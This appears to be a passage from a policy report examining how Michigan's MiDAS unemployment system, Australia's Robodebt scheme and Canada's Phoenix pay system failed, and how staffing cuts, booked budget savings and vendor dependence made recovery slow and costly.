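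The agency handled easy claims much better than difficult ones. In April 2020 it made 90 percent of first payments within three weeks of finding someone eligible, up from an earlier average of 85 percent. But it resolved only 20 percent of about 37,000 eligibility disputes within three weeks, down from the usual 74 percent. Software could speed up straightforward payments, but disputed claims had to wait for an adjudicator.

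MiDAS made that wait longer by flagging 540,000 of 1.7m claims for possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. Some of the flags were justified, because criminals were filing false claims on a large scale. But Bridge Michigan reports that the system also routinely flagged parents who couldn't work because they were at home with their children.

The agency hired faster than normal budgets would have allowed, reaching 4,410 workers by April 2021. The Michigan Chamber's *Advocacy News* (2022) notes that the agency brought back former employees and retirees in addition to hiring temporary staff. The returning workers already knew the rules, but there were far too few of them.

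State auditors examined this hiring in a report released in March 2022. According to Bridge Michigan's coverage, some workers waited between 15 and 165 days after they started for training in basic matters, such as Social Security rules. The agency had not run background checks on 5,500 part-time workers. At least 71 people had a history of financial crime, according to SBAM (2022), a small-business association. Staff supplied by temporary agencies committed $3.8m in fraud. In a sample of 136 contract workers, 63 could still get into state databases more than a month after leaving.

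The agency grew to nearly six times its size in about a year, one of the fastest rebuilds of a public agency on record here by headcount. But many of the new workers could not yet do an adjudicator's job, and the agency had too few experienced people to teach them. The earlier cuts probably did the most harm by contributing to this shortage. Even if everyone employed in March 2020 had stayed, there would have been almost five newcomers for each of them a year later. If the 432 workers lost in the earlier cuts had also still been there, and total staffing had been the same, there would have been fewer than three newcomers per experienced worker. This comparison overstates the effect of the cuts, though, because some of the 432 would have left by 2020 anyway.

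The payment errors were much larger than the staff fraud. Auditors estimated in 2021 that the agency had overpaid $3.9bn in pandemic claims. In 2023 they estimated that $10.2bn had gone to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, as Bridge Michigan reported. Untrained recruits don't deserve most of the blame. Agency leaders had told the governor's office in April 2020 that paying quickly risked overpayments, according to Michigan Public's *Audit* (2021), and politicians of both parties were pressing for speed. Federal rules were also new and kept changing.

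The agency made two further mistakes early in the pandemic. From 28 March 2020 it moved its entire Investigations Division to other work, leaving nobody in it until a few employees returned on 22 May. From 5 April to 19 May, a programming error let payments go out before the anti-fraud program had checked the claims. Outside consultants estimated that likely impostors received $2.7bn to $2.8bn, nearly all of it in the first 90 days of the pandemic. Because the two mistakes overlapped, it is hard to say how much each one cost.

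The Investigations Division is also a small example of a staffing cut and its reversal. The agency emptied it almost immediately and did not fully restore it until January 2021, over nine months later. The investigators still worked for the agency and knew their jobs, but they were needed elsewhere because the work they had been moved to continued.

After that, the investigators the agency added were mostly temporary. It gave the division 30 limited-term staff in January 2021, nearly 50 by October 2023 and nearly 80 in 2024. A $2.6m federal grant paid for many of the posts in 2023. By then the work was growing quickly, and the agency opened 30,938 new investigations in less than a full year. Temporary posts were a sensible way to clear old cases, but the agency could lose its newly trained investigators when the money ran out.

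### Why MiDAS lasted until 2026

The agency kept a system its own director wanted to overhaul partly because it depended on the vendor. The state could not readily change MiDAS itself, and in the first months of the pandemic it asked the developer, FAST Enterprises of Colorado, for more than 150 changes. FAST supplied the software but not the adjudicators, unlike the contractors in Indiana's welfare contract with IBM. The state extended FAST's contract year by year, once for $4.28m, and Gray acknowledged in 2020 that the state was not ready to replace the company when the contract expired that August.

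This limited what the adjudicators could do, even after they regained their authority. MiDAS had no function for deciding certain kinds of fraud in the federal pandemic programs, such as a claimant submitting false documents to qualify, so staff could not impose the penalties the law required. The agency asked for a fix in June 2022 and was still waiting in December 2023. It blamed its slow response partly on an ageing system and partly on "vendor dependence".

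Replacing MiDAS took longer than planned. The agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte in November 2022 and signed a contract in April 2023, expecting to finish by 2025. In November 2025 it was still announcing a mid-December launch, according to *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025). The tax functions of the new system, MiUI, went live on 23 February 2026. The agency planned to add the benefit functions that summer, according to *UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade* (2026).

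MiUI replaced MiDAS for benefit claims on 9 November 2026. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the agency has moved existing claims to the new system and that the old web portal, the part of MiDAS workers used, is permanently offline. MiDAS had lasted 13 years, including more than 11 after the agency stopped letting it decide fraud cases alone.

The changeover required the agency to close its website accounts, phone lines and local offices from 2 to 9 November while staff moved the records (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). The agency let people certify their claims retroactively instead of taking certifications by hand. It evidently found it easier to stop work than to carry on without a computer system, although a planned closure doesn't test whether staff could have done the work manually.

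Under MiUI, claimants can also no longer file new claims by phone or certify claims through the automated phone line. State officials say that automating routine work will let staff give more attention to complicated claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). That is a better plan than using the savings to cut staff, provided the agency can afford to keep them. In October 2026, Michigan and 13 other states sued the Department of Labor for taking back several million dollars meant for improving unemployment systems (Hedin, *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*, 2026).

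## Australia after Robodebt

Michigan's unemployment agency struggled to rehire partly because its funding fell along with unemployment. Australia's government made it expensive to return to human review by counting on savings from automation before it had collected them. The Robodebt scheme compared tax and benefit records to find people the government might have overpaid, and demanded the money back. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran it from 2015 to 2020 through Centrelink, which pays benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

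### What compliance officers did

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. Before 2015, the department compared the earnings people had reported with the annual figures their employers gave the tax office, and treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer checked the person's file and contacted them to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records. These showed which fortnights, if any, the department had overpaid.

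Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Robodebt left out most of this work. The system directed people online to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure, it spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit they had received.

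Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$500 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department appears to have overpaid her by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, so it bills her for A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

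The department had good evidence of this problem before it started. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. About 60 percent of people in a 2015 pilot did not respond to the department, so averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, it had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

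From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, opening as many cases in a week as its officers used to review in a year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives the number of reviews at each stage, using evidence supplied to the Commission.

| Stage of the scheme | Reviews | Years of work at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online system, from July 2016 | 220,439 | 11 |
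| Revised system, from early 2017 | 681,292 | 34 |
| Final system, from October 2018 | 247,459 | 12 |
| Total | 1,149,190 | 57 |

This works out at about 340,000 reviews a year until November 2019, 17 times the old number. The original staff could never have handled so many, so returning to human review also meant giving up most of the caseload. The Commission thought the 20,000 files a year had probably already yielded most of the money the department could recover, so the loss would have been smaller than it sounds. Nobody knows how many of the extra debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

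Robodebt is an unusual example of a staffing cut because nobody had been doing most of the reviews it automated. The Commission's overview does not describe a layoff of compliance officers, but the savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. The compliance team's phone number was deliberately left off the letters, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The agency's total staff also fell, from 31,000 in 2012–13 to 26,600 by the time it began hiring again in 2023, according to YourLifeChoices' *Centrelink to boost staff by 3000 to cut waiting times*.

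### How a forecast saving enters the budget

Australia's budget sets out spending for the coming year and projections for the three years after that. Officials call these projections the forward estimates. A forecast saving becomes part of them in several steps:

1. A department estimates the saving. For the first three years of tax records, officials expected 866,857 reviews to bring in A$1.1bn, or about A$1,270 per review.
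2. The department agrees the estimate with the Department of Finance, and a minister takes the proposal to the Cabinet committee that decides on spending. The committee approved Robodebt on 25 March 2015.
3. The government publishes the saving in the budget. Robodebt was the largest part of a package expected to save A$1.7bn over five years. Ministers can then use the expected money for other programmes or to show a smaller deficit.
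4. Officials start the next budget from the new, lower projections. Nobody has to make a further decision to keep the saving, but a minister who wants to cancel it has to ask colleagues to spend more than they had planned.
5. That minister generally also has to find an offset, meaning a saving of the same size somewhere else.

Suppose a department replaces staff with software, books a saving of A$100m a year, and finds two years later that the software doesn't work. To rehire the staff, the minister would have to cut A$100m from another programme. That programme's supporters would object, and the money would only pay for work the department used to do routinely.

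The government extended Robodebt to more years of tax records in its budget updates of late 2015 and late 2016. The savings it expected from the scheme between 2014–15 and 2021–22 eventually grew to A$4.772bn.

Pressure to find offsets for the 2015–16 budget also helped create the scheme. The Commission found that this pressure pushed the proposal forward before its designers thought it was ready. Andrew Whitecross, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, told the Commission that the A$1.2bn forecast had come from a calculation, "but the number itself was a goal of the process" (Canberra Daily, *Key robodebt figures front royal commission*).

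Most ministers on the Cabinet committee had little chance of catching the problem. Robodebt was in one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio that year, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The document given to ministers didn't mention averaging and said the department's method of calculating overpayments would not change. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the submission was being prepared. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, had signed a briefing in February that said the scheme would need a change in the law. But the proposal he then took to the committee said no new law was required, so it was likely to mislead ministers who had not followed its development.

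The scheme delivered an estimated A$406m, less than 9 percent of what the government had budgeted. It cost A$971m to run and wind up, for a net loss of A$565m. Stopping early would almost certainly have saved money. But the budget baseline already included the forecast savings, so a minister who proposed stopping would have appeared to be giving up billions. Canada's government also counted savings from its Phoenix pay system before achieving them.

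Accounting conventions may have made this worse. Australian budget updates separate the effects of new policy decisions from revisions to forecasts. If a scheme collects less than expected, the government can record the shortfall as a forecast revision. Cancelling the scheme is a policy decision, which ministers have to defend and normally offset. Ministers can therefore find it easier to let a scheme fall short for years than to admit it has failed and cancel it.

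### The price of going back to manual reviews

In January 2017, while newspapers were running many stories about false debts, the chief of staff to human services minister Alan Tudge asked the department how much the budget would save if staff calculated the debts. The department replied that manual processes would save A$150m and automation A$1.2bn, according to The New Daily's *Minister at height of Robodebt scandal gives evidence* (2023). Going back to manual work would therefore have lost A$1.05bn, or seven eighths, of the expected saving.

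This is the clearest evidence that booked savings hindered human review, but it doesn't prove that they were the deciding factor. Tudge told the Commission he did not know what he had thought about the possible savings at the time. The Commission accepted that he believed Cabinet's decision bound him to keep the scheme's main features. It also concluded that he could have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

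The savings had become politically important by then. In December 2016, the expanded scheme contributed significantly to the government's plan for a balanced budget. Inside the department, managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, according to passages from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The Commission concluded that this focus meant it was "never an option to stop".

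Tudge brought people back into part of the process. From 2017, a staff member had to complete a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This was at most a partial formal reversal, because staff were still applying the same rule. Over the next three financial years, the department used averaging for 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations. A whistleblower had also said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. Like the staff who applied wage averaging at Michigan's unemployment agency, these officers took part in decisions without the authority to reject a bad rule.

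### Staffing caps and contract workers

The online system worked so badly that the department still had to bring in large numbers of workers to handle enquiries, at first mostly on short-term contracts. In 2018 it also turned to labour hire, in which a private company employs the workers and supplies them to the department. Renée Leon, who ran the department at the time, told the Commission that the government had to let people speak to a staff member but did not want more public servants for the job.

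A staffing cap limits how many public servants an agency may employ. Workers supplied by a private company don't count towards it, so an agency at its cap can pay a company for work that it can't hire its own staff to do. Katy Gallagher, then the opposition's finance spokesperson, accused the government of using caps to hollow out the public service and then paying private companies to do the same work. She put the bill for Robodebt at A$130m. Her statement was partisan, but the figure came from answers to questions in the Senate.

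An agency can add people quickly through labour hire, but a staffing cap makes it hard to keep them. When the contract ends, the workers leave with what they have learned, and the agency must train the next group. Some frontline staff told the Commission that they had received too little training and felt at risk of making wrong decisions, although the Commission warned that their experience might not be typical.

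These workers also did little to restore the old system of review, because the department hired them to keep Robodebt running. The cost of employing them was one reason the scheme could never deliver the promised savings. The budget assumed that the automation would succeed, so the department could add staff to support it more easily than it could pay for an alternative.

### How the scheme ended

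The law eventually forced the government to stop. In 2019, two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with an uneven income, and the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, reached a similar conclusion in September. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data. The whole scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

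This meant ministers could no longer defend averaging by pointing to the savings, because the government had no legal right to the money. It refunded A$746m to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts worth A$1.751bn. This financial reversal was fairly quick once the government accepted that it would lose in court. The department didn't have to train anyone to investigate earnings, because it cancelled averaged debts without first working out what each person owed.

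The new Labor government, elected in May 2022, also dropped roughly 200,000 unfinished reviews that year. At the old rate, compliance officers would have needed ten years to finish them. Some of the people under review may have been overpaid, but leaving them under suspicion for years would have been a poor way to find out. An office with a backlog of benefit claims has a harder problem, because it can't drop the claims of people who are waiting for money.

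Better data has also changed the officers' job. In July 2019 the department began using data from Single Touch Payroll, a system through which employers report wages as they pay them. Officers should therefore need to reconstruct old earnings from payslips less often. The Commission did not compare the new process with Robodebt in detail, but noted that some of the legal questions about sharing data might still apply.

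The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations, which the government counts as 56 and a closing observation about the secrecy of Cabinet documents. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56, some only in principle, and rejected the closing observation. The recommendations include more face-to-face help, more social workers and a possible training college for staff. None specifies a number of compliance officers.

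Six of the recommendations deal with the budget process. For instance, a proposal must now include any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law, and officials must document the assumptions behind savings from compliance work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the budget reforms. These reforms should make it harder to put another unlawful saving in the budget, but they do little to help a minister remove a saving that is already there.

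As with other new spending, the government looked for savings to cover its response to the inquiry. It provided A$22.1m over four years and A$4.8m a year after that, according to Gallagher, Shorten and colleagues in *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. A month later, InDaily Queensland's *Mr Moneybags* (2023) reported that ministers had found nearly A$10bn in savings to cover new spending, including the response.

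### What the new staff did

The larger staffing increase came from a separate decision in November 2023, when the government announced A$228m for 3,000 new workers at Services Australia, or A$76,000 per worker. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, presented this as a repair of earlier cuts, saying in the Department of Social Services' *3,000 Staffing Boost for Services Australia* that previous governments had removed more than 3,800 frontline staff.

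A spokesperson for the agency told SBS that the new workers would "predominantly" process claims and answer calls, so they did not replace the old compliance officers. Claims processing and the phone lines were in a bad state. Centrelink received about 8 million calls over the two months SBS examined, almost the same as a year earlier, but the share that got a message saying the lines were too busy rose from 21 to 35 percent. This looks like a shortage of capacity rather than a surge in demand.

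The recruits became useful fairly quickly. Brown's *More than 1m claims outstanding at Services Australia* reported that the agency had 1.1m outstanding claims in December 2023, and that its chief executive hoped to cut this to between 400,000 and 500,000. The backlog grew to 1.35m by early February 2024. Government News' *Services Australia says outstanding claims reduced by 66 per cent* reported that it had fallen to about 460,000 by 21 July. The agency therefore reached its target about eight months after the announcement. Shorten said in the Department of Social Services' *3,000 extra staff to help Services Australia* that claims and waiting times had started falling within weeks of the new staff's arrival.

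In their first months, the recruits processed 677,000 claims and answered 920,000 calls, according to the Department of Social Services. That is about 225 claims and 300 calls each. Waiting claims fell by 78 percent for Medicare online accounts and 77 percent for low-income cards, which were some of the largest falls. These claims are probably much simpler than an investigation of someone's past earnings, so the eight months are weak evidence of how long the agency would need to train compliance officers.

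The agency also had plenty of people to teach the recruits. Its 26,600 existing staff outnumbered them almost nine to one, whereas at Michigan's unemployment agency newcomers outnumbered pre-pandemic staff almost five to one. Australia's experience suggests that an agency can rebuild quickly if the work is fairly simple and most of its staff have stayed. The agency restored the speed of claims processing, at least for a while, but the published results for the new staff don't cover debt reviews.

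### Why the money appeared after 2022

If a new government could find money for 3,000 workers, perhaps the old one hadn't wanted to. A good deal of evidence supports this. Morrison, who took Robodebt to Cabinet, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop". The Commission found that Tudge's changes in 2017 were partly an attempt to save face, and that officials had hidden legal advice on the scheme from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. People with these motives might have kept the scheme going even if it had contributed nothing to the budget.

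But political will alone doesn't explain the timing. The government that created Robodebt stopped averaging two and a half years before it lost power, because its lawyers said it had to. The new government had strongly criticised the scheme but still took 18 months to announce the extra staff. Services got worse in the meantime. The average time to process an age pension claim rose from 33 days in 2021–22 to 61 days in figures running to August 2023, according to the NSW Liberals' *Services Australia staff splurge an admission of failure by Bill Shorten*. These numbers come from an opposition press release and were probably chosen because they were the worst, but Shorten also promised faster claims in his own announcement.

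Political will and budget baselines are therefore better seen as parts of one explanation. The baseline determines how much ministers have to give up, which they will do only if they have the political will. In 2017, going back to manual reviews meant giving up a forecast A$1.05bn for people whom ministers were publicly accusing of taking too much. In 2023, A$228m could shorten queues that annoyed a large part of the population. The second choice was far easier, even for a government that cared equally about both groups.

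The new money was temporary, too. The CPSU, the main public service union, had warned in *Union Win Services Australia to get 3000 more staff* that short-term posts would not fix the agency. A few months later, The Canberra Times' *Shorten Services Australia processes 500000 backlogged claims* reported a push to make the A$228m ongoing, so that the agency would not have to adjust other parts of its budget.

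The May 2024 budget provided A$1.8bn, but only until mid-2026. It paid for 4,030 additional staff in 2024–25 and 3,530 in 2025–26, a planned drop of 500 (Services Australia, 2024). These numbers probably include many of the 3,000 people already hired, since part of the money was to "maintain" the customer service workforce. The backlog figure of 460,000 dates from July 2024, before the drop, so it doesn't show whether the agency could keep up with fewer extra staff.

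In December 2025 the government, still looking for offsets, announced another A$20bn in savings and money moved between programmes, according to Hawker Britton's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook (2025-26)* (2025). In May 2026, when the staffing money was about to run out, the agency received a new package that built on the 2024 one. The package also included savings from money previously set aside for changes to income management, which controls how some people spend their benefits (Services Australia, 2026).

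## Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada booked the savings from its Phoenix payroll system in advance, as Australia did with Robodebt, and also cut staff before the software was ready. By early 2016 it had abolished about 1,200 pay advisor posts in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 posts in one new centre. It expected to save about $70m a year (all dollar amounts in this section are Canadian). Three audits and a Senate inquiry have made Phoenix the best-documented case of an organisation cutting staff before its software was ready.

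### What pay advisors did

In 2009 the government had about 290,000 employees and paid them through a 40-year-old system that left much of the work to people. About 2,000 pay advisors entered changes, answered employees' questions and corrected mistakes, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). A change could be as simple as a new bank account or as complicated as parental leave. Employees also expected advisors to explain their retirement options, according to an older study by the Public Service Human Resources Management Agency of Canada.

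The payroll follows more than 80,000 rules, which come from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. Some of these rules govern acting pay, which employees earn while temporarily doing a superior's job. If a manager reports the assignment late, someone has to recalculate the employee's pay for every period since it began. Phoenix gained a function for this in March 2017, a year after its launch, but 40 percent of acting-pay requests still needed some manual work because there were so many possible situations. Phoenix also couldn't automatically apply the shift rules for prison officers, nurses and coast guard crews, who make up almost a tenth of federal employees.

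Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible for the payroll, chose a commercial software package and hired IBM to adapt it. In 2012 IBM said that building and launching the system would cost $274m, but the department had approval to spend only $155m. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions instead of asking for more money, as the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes. They left the expected savings unchanged.

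### Moving the work to Miramichi

The new centre opened in 2012 in Miramichi, New Brunswick. An audit official told senators that advisors had to move there to keep doing this work, and that very few of the 1,200 who received notice agreed to (Senate Committee on National Finance, *The Phoenix Pay Problem*, 2018). The centre had to hire many people with little experience. The department would have lost some of the old expertise anyway. It had warned in 2007 that the system relied on staff who would soon retire.

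Before the move, each advisor handled an average of 184 employees' files. The department expected this to rise to 200 in Miramichi and then to 400 once Phoenix arrived. In July 2015, Miramichi's advisors could handle only about 150 each, which the auditors blamed mostly on a lack of training and experience. Because the advisors were still using the old software, the fall from 184 to 150 is the clearest available measure of how losing experienced staff affected productivity.

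The reduction in posts did even more damage than the advisors' inexperience. The centre was due to serve 184,000 employees, but 460 advisors with 150 files each could handle only 69,000 files, so Phoenix had to make up for the other 115,000. At the old rate of 184 files each, the advisors would have handled about 84,600. Inexperience therefore explains about 15,600 files of the shortfall, and the other 99,400 reflect a plan to do the work with far fewer people.

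### Why the government launched anyway

The centre's staff, the unions and IBM all warned that Phoenix wasn't ready. Executives had cancelled the only planned pilot in June 2015 because of major defects. In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system in parallel.

By January 2016 the staffing cut had become a reason to go ahead with the launch. That month, officials told department heads that a delay could leave too little money and too few advisors to keep the old system running. IBM had asked to postpone the launch until July and August. One of its representatives told the Senate committee that managers insisted on April at the latest because the advisors had already received their notices.

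IBM had an obvious interest in blaming its client, but Carla Qualtrough, the minister who later took over Phoenix, gave a similar explanation: "We didn't have people to run the system." She was also defending her own government's decision. The audit official who spoke to senators thought it might have been possible for a while to go back to the old system, which was still paying employees of 67 departments until April 2016. But the auditors had not checked whether enough people remained to run it for everyone.

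The department had little manual fallback. It finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff dealt with the problems. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, which summarises an independent review, lists having "reduced capacity too early" among the project's failings.

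### How the backlog grew

Phoenix went live in 34 departments in February 2016 and in the other 67 in April. These are the numbers of pay requests waiting at the Miramichi centre:

| Date | Requests waiting |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | 41,800 |
| January 2016 | 95,600 |
| April 2016 | 206,200 |
| June 2017 | 494,500 |
| January 2018 | 633,000 |
| May 2018 | 596,000 |
| March 2026 | 206,000 |

The first four figures come from the auditors and the others from the department, whose counts leave out some kinds of request. In 2017 the auditors' count was about 29 percent higher than the department's, so the later figures may be too low by comparison.

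The backlog more than doubled in the year before Phoenix launched, so Phoenix can't have started it. But some of that growth may have been old work moved from one office to another. The department had been moving files to Miramichi in stages, and an auditor said in testimony published on openparliament.ca that the number of employees with outstanding requests rose as the files arrived.

Between the launch and June 2017, the centre completed more requests than it received in only two months. The share of employees with an error in their pay rose from 30 percent in April 2016 to 51 percent a year later. By June 2017 the government owed 51,000 underpaid employees $228m, and 59,000 overpaid employees owed it $295m. A union leader told senators about an employee who returned from disability leave and received no pay for two months.

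The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem. At first it thought the problem was mostly that employees, managers and advisors didn't understand how to enter information. That explanation was partly true, but it delayed the search for faults in the software. By June 2017 the department had analysed 6 of Phoenix's roughly 200 custom programs.

### How a backlog feeds itself

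Phoenix works best when staff enter changes as they happen. If a promotion reaches the system two months late, Phoenix has already issued several paycheques at the old salary, and an advisor has to calculate and pay the difference. If the late entry is a resignation, the government has to recover money from a former employee. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) notes that late processing makes a transaction more complex and slower to complete. It also creates new errors. Late entry or processing causes about 70 percent of overpayments, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

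This can trap an organisation in a growing backlog. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests a week, each request takes an hour, and its staff work 1,050 hours a week. Then a bad software launch leaves it with 2,000 unfinished requests, and each late request takes 1.2 hours. If the staff work through the queue in order, every request is late by the time they reach it, so they can finish only 875 a week. The backlog grows by 125 a week, even though staffing and the number of new requests haven't changed.

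The office could clear the backlog in 48 weeks by processing new requests first. These would take 1,000 hours a week, leaving 50 hours, enough for about 42 old requests. But some people would wait nearly a year while newer requests went ahead of theirs. The department adopted a version of this approach in 2024–25, when it made processing new transactions on time one of its three priorities. In September 2025, 7 percent of the late transactions were more than six years old.

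The backlog also grew for other reasons. For about half of every pay cycle, advisors couldn't use parts of Phoenix because entering data while it calculated pay caused errors. Departments often had too little time to check paycheques before they went out, so the errors they missed led to new requests. Some requests in the queue were probably duplicates, but an advisor had to open each one to find out. Emergency salary advances added work too, and the government later had to recover them. Correctional Service Canada, which runs the federal prisons, told the Senate Committee on National Finance (2018) that it had made about 10,000 advances to some 3,000 employees.

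### Rebuilding the workforce

Once the department recognised the problem, it hired quickly. It opened satellite offices across the country with more than 250 advisors, officials told the Senate of Canada. By mid-2017 the department and the rest of the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 pay staff, more than the 1,200 posts abolished. The centre's compensation staff grew from 550 at the launch to more than 1,600 by June 2018, according to the deputy minister's testimony on openparliament.ca. By headcount, the government had reversed the cut in little more than two years.

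Many of the new people could not yet do the old advisors' job. An official quoted on openparliament.ca said that the department generally hired people without pay experience and gave them about 12 weeks of training. In April 2018, more than a third of pay-processing staff had joined that winter or spring. Workers in Miramichi told senators that they received four days of training on Phoenix itself. They also wanted the general compensation course, which the centre had cut from 18 months to 12, restored to 18 months. The 12-week and 12-month courses probably prepared people for different jobs, since some recruits were supposed to handle only simple transactions, but one of their representatives said they soon had to take on complex ones.

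The centre also had trouble keeping staff. Sutherland (2019) reported in *PSAC calling for return of Phoenix incentives* that the government offered advisors incentive payments of $4,000 and double-time pay.

Money was less of an obstacle than in Australia. In late 2016 and spring 2017 the government told the departments using the centre that it would not take the planned savings out of their budgets, which removed much of the budget baseline problem. Correctional Service Canada kept $8m this way and spent it on extra help. But the pay department still got its own money piecemeal until the 2018 budget. A senior official said that budget's funding would finally let it offer permanent jobs.

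The centre had also organised its work badly by dividing requests by type, so an employee with six problems might have needed six people to fix them. From December 2017 it tested "pods", teams that each dealt with all the pay problems of a few departments. In the pilot, 25 advisors served three departments with 10,000 employees, and the backlog fell by 30 percent. The pods brought back some of what the government had lost when it closed the departments' own pay offices, because advisors again knew the people and rules they dealt with. Correctional Service Canada went further and brought 37 of its former compensation staff into a joint unit with the centre. They knew the service's pay rules but still had to learn Phoenix.

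### How far the recovery has gone

Progress since 2018 has been slow and uneven. The Senate committee calculated that at its early 2018 pace, the centre would need more than five years to clear the requests then waiting. In April 2023 the backlog was growing again, which the department's *Public Service Pay Centre dashboard as of April 26, 2023* (2023) attributes to rising demand and the difficulty of the remaining cases.

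A decade after Phoenix launched, the department had still not fully restored pay service by its own standard, though far fewer transactions were waiting. In March 2026 there were 206,000, which by the department's calculation was 65 percent below the January 2018 peak. About 74,000 of them were not late. But 92,000 were more than a year old, and the department had aimed to have none that old by then. It was processing 87 percent of ordinary transactions on time, short of its 95 percent goal.

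Reported pay accuracy looks much better, averaging 98.4 percent in late 2025. Yet the auditors found that 29 percent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. The two figures may be compatible. If 1.6 percent of paycheques are wrong and errors are spread randomly, about 34 percent of employees will have at least one error in a year of 26 paycheques. This estimate is rough because the same people probably have repeated errors, and the two measures may not count the same mistakes.

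By March 2025 the centre had more than 1,800 compensation staff, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). They served about 260,000 employees, or roughly 144 each. The old departmental advisors had served 184 each, and the department had promised 400. Part of the gap exists because staff are also clearing old cases. Even so, the expected productivity gain has not arrived. In the month to 25 March 2026, people processed 79,000 transactions manually and automation handled 25,000.

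### What the government pays now

The centre and its advisors cost $318.4m in 2025–26, according to the Government of Canada's final figures, about four and a half times the promised annual saving of $70m. Running the whole pay operation, including computer support, cost $785.6m. The government spent another $255.4m on testing a replacement for Phoenix.

These totals overstate the loss because any payroll system would need staff and computers, wages have risen since 2009, and the government now pays more people. In 2018 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees government spending, estimated the unplanned cost at about $2.2bn over the seven years to 2022–23, with regular costs of $336m a year from 2018 onwards. The government would have needed more than 30 years of the promised savings to cover the $2.2bn.

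### The departments that kept their advisors

The other 55 departments and agencies moved to the same software but kept their roughly 800 advisors. They should have done much better than the 46 that lost their advisors if the staffing cut mattered a great deal, and about as badly if Phoenix alone caused the pay problems.

The data needed to compare the Miramichi centre with the 55 departments are missing. The 2017 audit counted requests waiting at the centre, but the departments had no equivalent figures, which the government only began collecting that spring. The auditors' error rates cover both groups together.

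The audits show that keeping pay advisors was not enough to avoid problems. The auditors examined seven departments, two of which processed their own pay, and all seven had significant difficulty getting accurate information into Phoenix on time.

The Senate committee compared one organisation from each group. Statistics Canada had kept its advisors, and in March 2018 about 1,500 of its 7,500 employees, or 20 percent, had an open pay case. Correctional Service Canada had laid off all its compensation staff as the work moved to Miramichi, and more than 12,000 of its 18,000 employees, about two thirds, had open cases. Statistics Canada's officials attributed much of their lower rate to their advisors' knowledge of the workforce.

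The cut may not explain the whole 47-point difference, because the two organisations differed in other ways. Many prison staff work shifts and earn allowances that Phoenix handled badly. Statistics Canada had its own personnel system, which fed data to Phoenix, and analysts who could find the most urgent cases. It had stayed out of the centre partly because its workforce was unusual. Some of its problems may also have started in Miramichi, because employees who transfer between departments can bring unresolved pay problems with them.

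Statistics Canada, which had laid off none of its advisors, also had to add 18 people to cope with Phoenix. This increased its payroll team by about two thirds, to 45, which is good evidence that the software created a lot of extra work everywhere.

A payroll failure in Australia also shows that a government can have a disastrous launch without cutting staff first. Queensland's health department increased its payroll staff from 550 to 650 to help build and test a new system, but had serious pay errors after the launch in 2010. It then raised the number to 900 and spent more than $1.2bn on the recovery over eight years.

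It seems most likely that Phoenix would have caused serious trouble anyway and that cutting pay advisors made it much worse. The centre was already short of capacity under the old software, and the loss of those advisors made it harder to delay the launch. But nobody can say how many of the 494,500 requests, or how much of the $2.2bn, the government would have avoided by keeping its staff.

### Replacing Phoenix

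The government now plans to replace Phoenix and more than 30 personnel systems with Dayforce, a commercial system. The preliminary cost estimate is $4.2bn, excluding what individual departments will have to spend on the move. Three organisations are due to switch first, in 2027–28. In January 2026 the pay department brought the date for moving everyone forward from 2034 to March 2031, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems for so long.

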